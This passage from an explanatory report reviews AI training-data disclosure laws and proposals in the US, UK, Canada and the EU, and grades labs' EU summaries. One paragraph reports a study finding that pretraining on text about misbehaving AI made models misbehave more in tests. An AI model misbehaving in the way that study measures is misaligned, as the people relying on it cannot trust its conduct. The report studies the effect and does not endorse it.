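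A model may also memorise and repeat private information from its training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong et al., 2025) examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions. It found thousands of identity documents, including passports and credit cards, and more than 800 job applications. Questioning a model can't rule out such material, because the model may have memorised a document that it never reproduces.

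Finally, training data can help explain why a model behaves as it does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more in tests, while extra text about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misbehaviour from 45% to 9%. These models are small by frontier standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But to check whether something similar explains a frontier model's behaviour, outsiders would need to know how much of this text its developer used, which developers don't disclose.

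Researchers would not always need a public release for this. A lab could let a few of them inspect the data in confidence, as OpenAI did for the Times, which would reveal much less to competitors.

### Supporters of transparency who doubt the current laws

Some of the sharpest criticism of the disclosure laws comes from people who want more transparency. Two of Shen's co-authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their paper with Shen identifies three fallacies in data transparency policy, each involving a gap between a law's stated goals and its actual effects.

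The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. For example, a law meant to protect copyright may require developers to disclose only whether their training data includes copyrighted works. Nearly every large model's data does, so the disclosure doesn't help any particular owner.

Enforcement falls short both in making companies publish and in checking what they publish. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped checking random samples. Training data is harder to test than food. The likely civil penalty under AB 2013 is at most $2,500 per violation, while an honest summary could invite a copyright suit worth far more, so a developer might sensibly decide to risk the fine.

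Even accurate disclosure may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. Few consumers will read a long account of data sources, and those who object to what they find may have no alternative if every good model was trained on much the same internet data.

Shen and colleagues want legislators to choose one clear goal for each disclosure, set a standard format, and put a named, properly funded agency in charge, with penalties proportionate to the violation. They recommend writing the disclosures for journalists, academics, non-profits and litigants who can interpret them for everyone else. They also want computer scientists to develop better ways of checking whether a work is in a dataset, so that a developer could prove a claim about its data while revealing less of it.

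In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents leaves out why the developer chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run crawlers, for instance, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr adds that dataset documentation tends to make a messy process look orderly afterwards, so readers can't see that other decisions were possible. His earlier interviews with dataset creators support this. In *The social construction of datasets*, he and Crawford found that creators relied on shortcuts both to compile data and to judge its quality.

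Orr wants disclosures to explain how developers built their datasets and why they made the choices they did. This would help a researcher studying bias more than a novelist looking for their book. It would also be harder to get, because the labs' trade secret argument is strongest for filtering rules and selection methods. A list of books reveals less about how a developer weighs and cleans its data, so copyright owners may be asking for something easier to grant than what Orr wants, even though their demand sounds more intrusive.

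### Proposals for disclosure of individual works

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, comes closest to what owners want. Senator Peter Welch reintroduced it in July 2025, and two House members introduced a companion bill in January 2026. The bill would let owners obtain a subpoena from a court clerk, without first filing a lawsuit, if they believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work. The developer would have to hand over copies of the relevant material or records that identify the works. If it failed to comply, courts would presume it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. That would give developers a reason to keep records, and owners could learn whether their own works were used without the developer publishing a full list for rivals to read.

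The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, relies on publication instead. Before releasing a model, developers would send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works used to train it, and the office would keep a public database. Its value would depend on whether the summaries listed individual titles or only categories of works. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

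In Britain, the House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 to add a transparency duty to a data bill, but the government resisted, and the final act only required the government to report on the subject. Edward Phelan then asked, in the petition *Protect creators' rights*, for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The petition had 10,463 signatures when the government replied on 27 August 2026, enough to require an answer but far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government agreed that transparency can help owners assert their rights. It did not commit to a legal duty, and said it was still reviewing what information would be useful and what developers could reasonably provide. The petition closed on 29 October.

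Canada is at an earlier stage. Its government closed a consultation on AI transparency in September. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) urged the government to require transparency about the works in training data.

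## What the European Union's required summaries reveal

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Britain and Canada are still considering this kind of duty. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, so the EU duty covers all frontier language models. It also covers models released under free and open-source licences.

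According to recital 107, in the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. It should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. These aims conflict, because copyright holders need to know about individual works.

The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the duty, had to settle the conflict by writing a template that every provider must use. The Commission published it in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July, nine days before the duty took effect.

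### How the template works

Providers must cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. They first report the amount of data by choosing one of three bands. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The bands are so wide that GPT-3's datasets, which held about 500 billion tokens, fall in the same one as datasets almost twenty times as large.

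How much providers must disclose about a source depends on its type. They must name and link to every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given modality (text, images, audio or video). For data licensed from rights holders, they only have to state whether they used any and for which modalities, because the European Commission reasons that those rights holders are parties to the contracts. Providers must name other private datasets if these are publicly known, and otherwise describe them in general terms.

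The questions on crawling are the most demanding. Providers must name their crawlers, explain how the crawlers behave, give the dates of collection and describe the kinds of site they scraped. They must also list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped ten million domains would have to name a million of them.

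Providers must then state whether they trained on users' conversations or on data from their other products. They must name any models on the market that generated synthetic data for them, and describe any remaining sources, such as books they scanned themselves. Finally, they explain how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The Commission protected trade secrets mainly by leaving questions out of the form. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or any individual works. They do have to name the main websites they scraped, although xAI argues in California that even this sort of information is a trade secret. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether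 the provider used a particular work.

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps in their summaries if they explain why they can't reasonably recover the information. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than the likely penalty in California.

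### Why critics called it too weak

Forty organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the template within a week. In *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by the record industry's trade body, IFPI, they called the idea that the template would deliver "sufficient" transparency "simply untrue" and "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". They complained that the Commission had largely ignored their feedback. Because they also attack two other Commission documents in the statement, they write little about particular questions on the form.

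*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the non-profit Open Future, objects to the EU template's wide size bands, its minimal questions about licensed data, and its acceptance of "general descriptions" of filtering. It predicts that companies will answer with boilerplate about "state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". Open Future had drafted its own template with the Mozilla Foundation, so it was partly defending its own work.

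Open Future also found a problem in the rule on domains. Its own draft asked for a separate list for each modality, but the Commission asked for the top 10% of domains "in a representative manner across all modalities", which a company could read as a single combined list. If text made up most of the data, that list might omit the websites that supplied a model's images. The Commission also didn't say how to compare the size of a video with the size of an article, so a company could count bytes or tokens, whichever gave the less revealing list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported the same two uncertainties soon after the template came out.

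These criticisms are reasonable, but website owners would still learn far more from the domain list than from any system card. The list would help authors less. If someone has uploaded a novelist's book to a document-sharing site, the novelist would see the site's name but wouldn't know whether the developer had copied the book.

### Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 23 July 2026, ten days before enforcement began, and published its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model with the same date. The table compares the summary's answers with those in the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5, an open model.

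| Template question | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from platforms like GitHub and Hugging Face | 18 datasets, with names and links |
| Licensed data | Yes, text and images | No |
| Other private datasets | Yes, covering "diverse domains and content types" | No |
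| Crawlers | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 | Yes, but no name |
| Top 10% of domains | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com and .org | No answer |
| User data | Yes | No |
| Synthetic data | Yes, with kinds of model but no names | Yes, but no details |
| Other sources | "Acquired physical texts" | No |
| Opt-outs | ClaudeBot respects robots.txt "where appropriate" | Respects opt-outs, and applies them to pages collected earlier |

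Anthropic discloses more in its EU summary than in its system cards. It confirms using Common Crawl, licensed data and, with users' permission, their chats and coding sessions. So the omission of user data from the Fable 5.1 system card was probably only a change in wording. Anthropic also says it may use data from its employees' work with internal models.

Anthropic's answer on domains is the weakest. It lists technical documentation, open-source software, text-based reference sites, document-sharing sites and maths sites, and says its data includes "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net" alongside sites from various countries. This doesn't help people find out whether Anthropic scraped their website.

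Anthropic could point to some loose drafting in its defence. The question's title refers to a "summary" of the most relevant domain names, and the European Commission's notice refers to a "summarised narrative form". But the instructions below the title specify a list and suggest attaching it as a file. The Commission's *General FAQ* also describes a list of the top 10% of domains, and ".com" doesn't seem to qualify as one.

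The only possible reference to books in Anthropic's summary is the sentence "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts." These texts are most likely the printed books that, according to court records, Anthropic bought and scanned. Anthropic does not give their titles, number or languages.

Anthropic says that some of Opus 5's synthetic data came from speech-to-text models, although it marks audio as not applicable to Opus 5. Speech-to-text models turn recordings into writing, so some of the training text presumably started as speech, but Anthropic doesn't say whose.

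Anthropic came close to fulfilling Open Future's prediction on illegal content. It says it takes protective measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" but doesn't say what it filters for.

Some of Apertus's answers are much more useful. Its developers link to public datasets, which website owners can download and search for their own pages. A match wouldn't prove that Apertus trained on a page, because the developers filtered the datasets further. They removed data from sites that had opted out by January 2025, including pages that crawlers had collected as far back as 2013. Anthropic describes no such step for the pages it took from Common Crawl.

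However, the Apertus summary is incomplete. Its developers answered "yes" to using crawlers but left out the crawler's name, its behaviour and the list of domains. They did the same with synthetic data. The form was also easier for them to fill in because they had no licensed archives or user conversations to describe.

### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, with a colleague from Mozilla, have tried to grade the summaries systematically. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks. One researcher marks a summary as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient on each check, and a second verifies the marks. They then weight each check from 1 to 25 by importance.

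Each summary receives two scores. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to measure whether people could act on the information. A summary needs 95% for an A+, 60% for a C+, 50% for a C and 40% for a D+.

Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 scored 56% for transparency (a C) and 49% for usefulness (a D+) in the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The breakdown suggests that the transparency score is generous. The summary got 100% for consistency and 84% for correctness, but only 40% for completeness. The graders generally assume that a statement is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it, and a company that says very little is unlikely to contradict itself. For crawled data, the summary scored just 24% for usefulness.

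The other leading labs received similar grades. These grades come from the AI Accountability Lab's public index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, as it stood on 2 December 2026.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
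| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |

The researchers chose both the checks and the weights, and *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) acknowledges that the weights are subjective. They also treat the template's optional questions as mandatory, to reward developers who go beyond the requirements. A lab can therefore lose marks for omissions the law allows, so a low grade doesn't prove a breach.

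The method also favours developers with simple data, because the researchers drop questions that don't apply and the template requires very little information about licensed material. Bria AI, which trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, scored 87% and 95% without having to name any licensors.

None of the top scorers competes at the frontier. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can complete the form, rich companies can too. That is a good response to complaints about the workload, but not to the complaint about trade secrets, since a team that already publishes its datasets reveals no secrets by naming them. Nvidia is a slightly better test because it is a large commercial company whose Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models earned a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

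The AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, posted on 7 August 2026, that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that Mistral hadn't named its crawler either. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they used. The archive comes out in dated versions, so without the date an outsider can't look up which pages a developer had.

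This also means the summaries can't yet show whether publishing domain names would harm a lab. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) predicts that the leading developers' lists would be nearly identical and reveal no real trade secrets. Two or three completed lists would test this prediction.

By 2 December the researchers had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. They also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which they could find none. Google made 14 of these models, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. IBM also made four, despite its record score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

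The researchers call this list preliminary because some of the missing summaries may exist. Even the ones they found were hard to locate. OpenAI, for instance, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. A single summary can also cover several models if their training data is the same. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Sol needed its own.

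### Compliance and enforcement

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty to publish a summary took effect, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models around the start of December. At first, each company published only a short passage about its training data, as Open Future documented. All three had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for models of this kind, in which they acknowledged the duty.

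In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not reply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was willing to impose fines but was still assessing which newer models the duty already covered. In March, Blankvoort and colleagues again reported no summaries from the leading developers.

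By 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the researchers had found 39 summaries. The timing suggests that the threat of fines did more to prompt publication than the legal duty alone, although the labs had also had longer to prepare. The AI Office had spent the previous year helping them, partly through what Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues".

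The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than that name suggests. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the regulator.

More than 30 companies received questions about how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

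Going by Virkkunen's description, a lab that had published a vague summary and answered the Commission's informal questions might not have received a copyright request. The Commission may have started with the clearest cases, since it is easier to prove that a summary is missing than that it is inadequate.

Companies must answer a formal request. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, order a company to take specific measures and, as a last resort, impose the 3% fine. On 2 December the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating compliance, and the lab's index listed no finding or fine against any provider.
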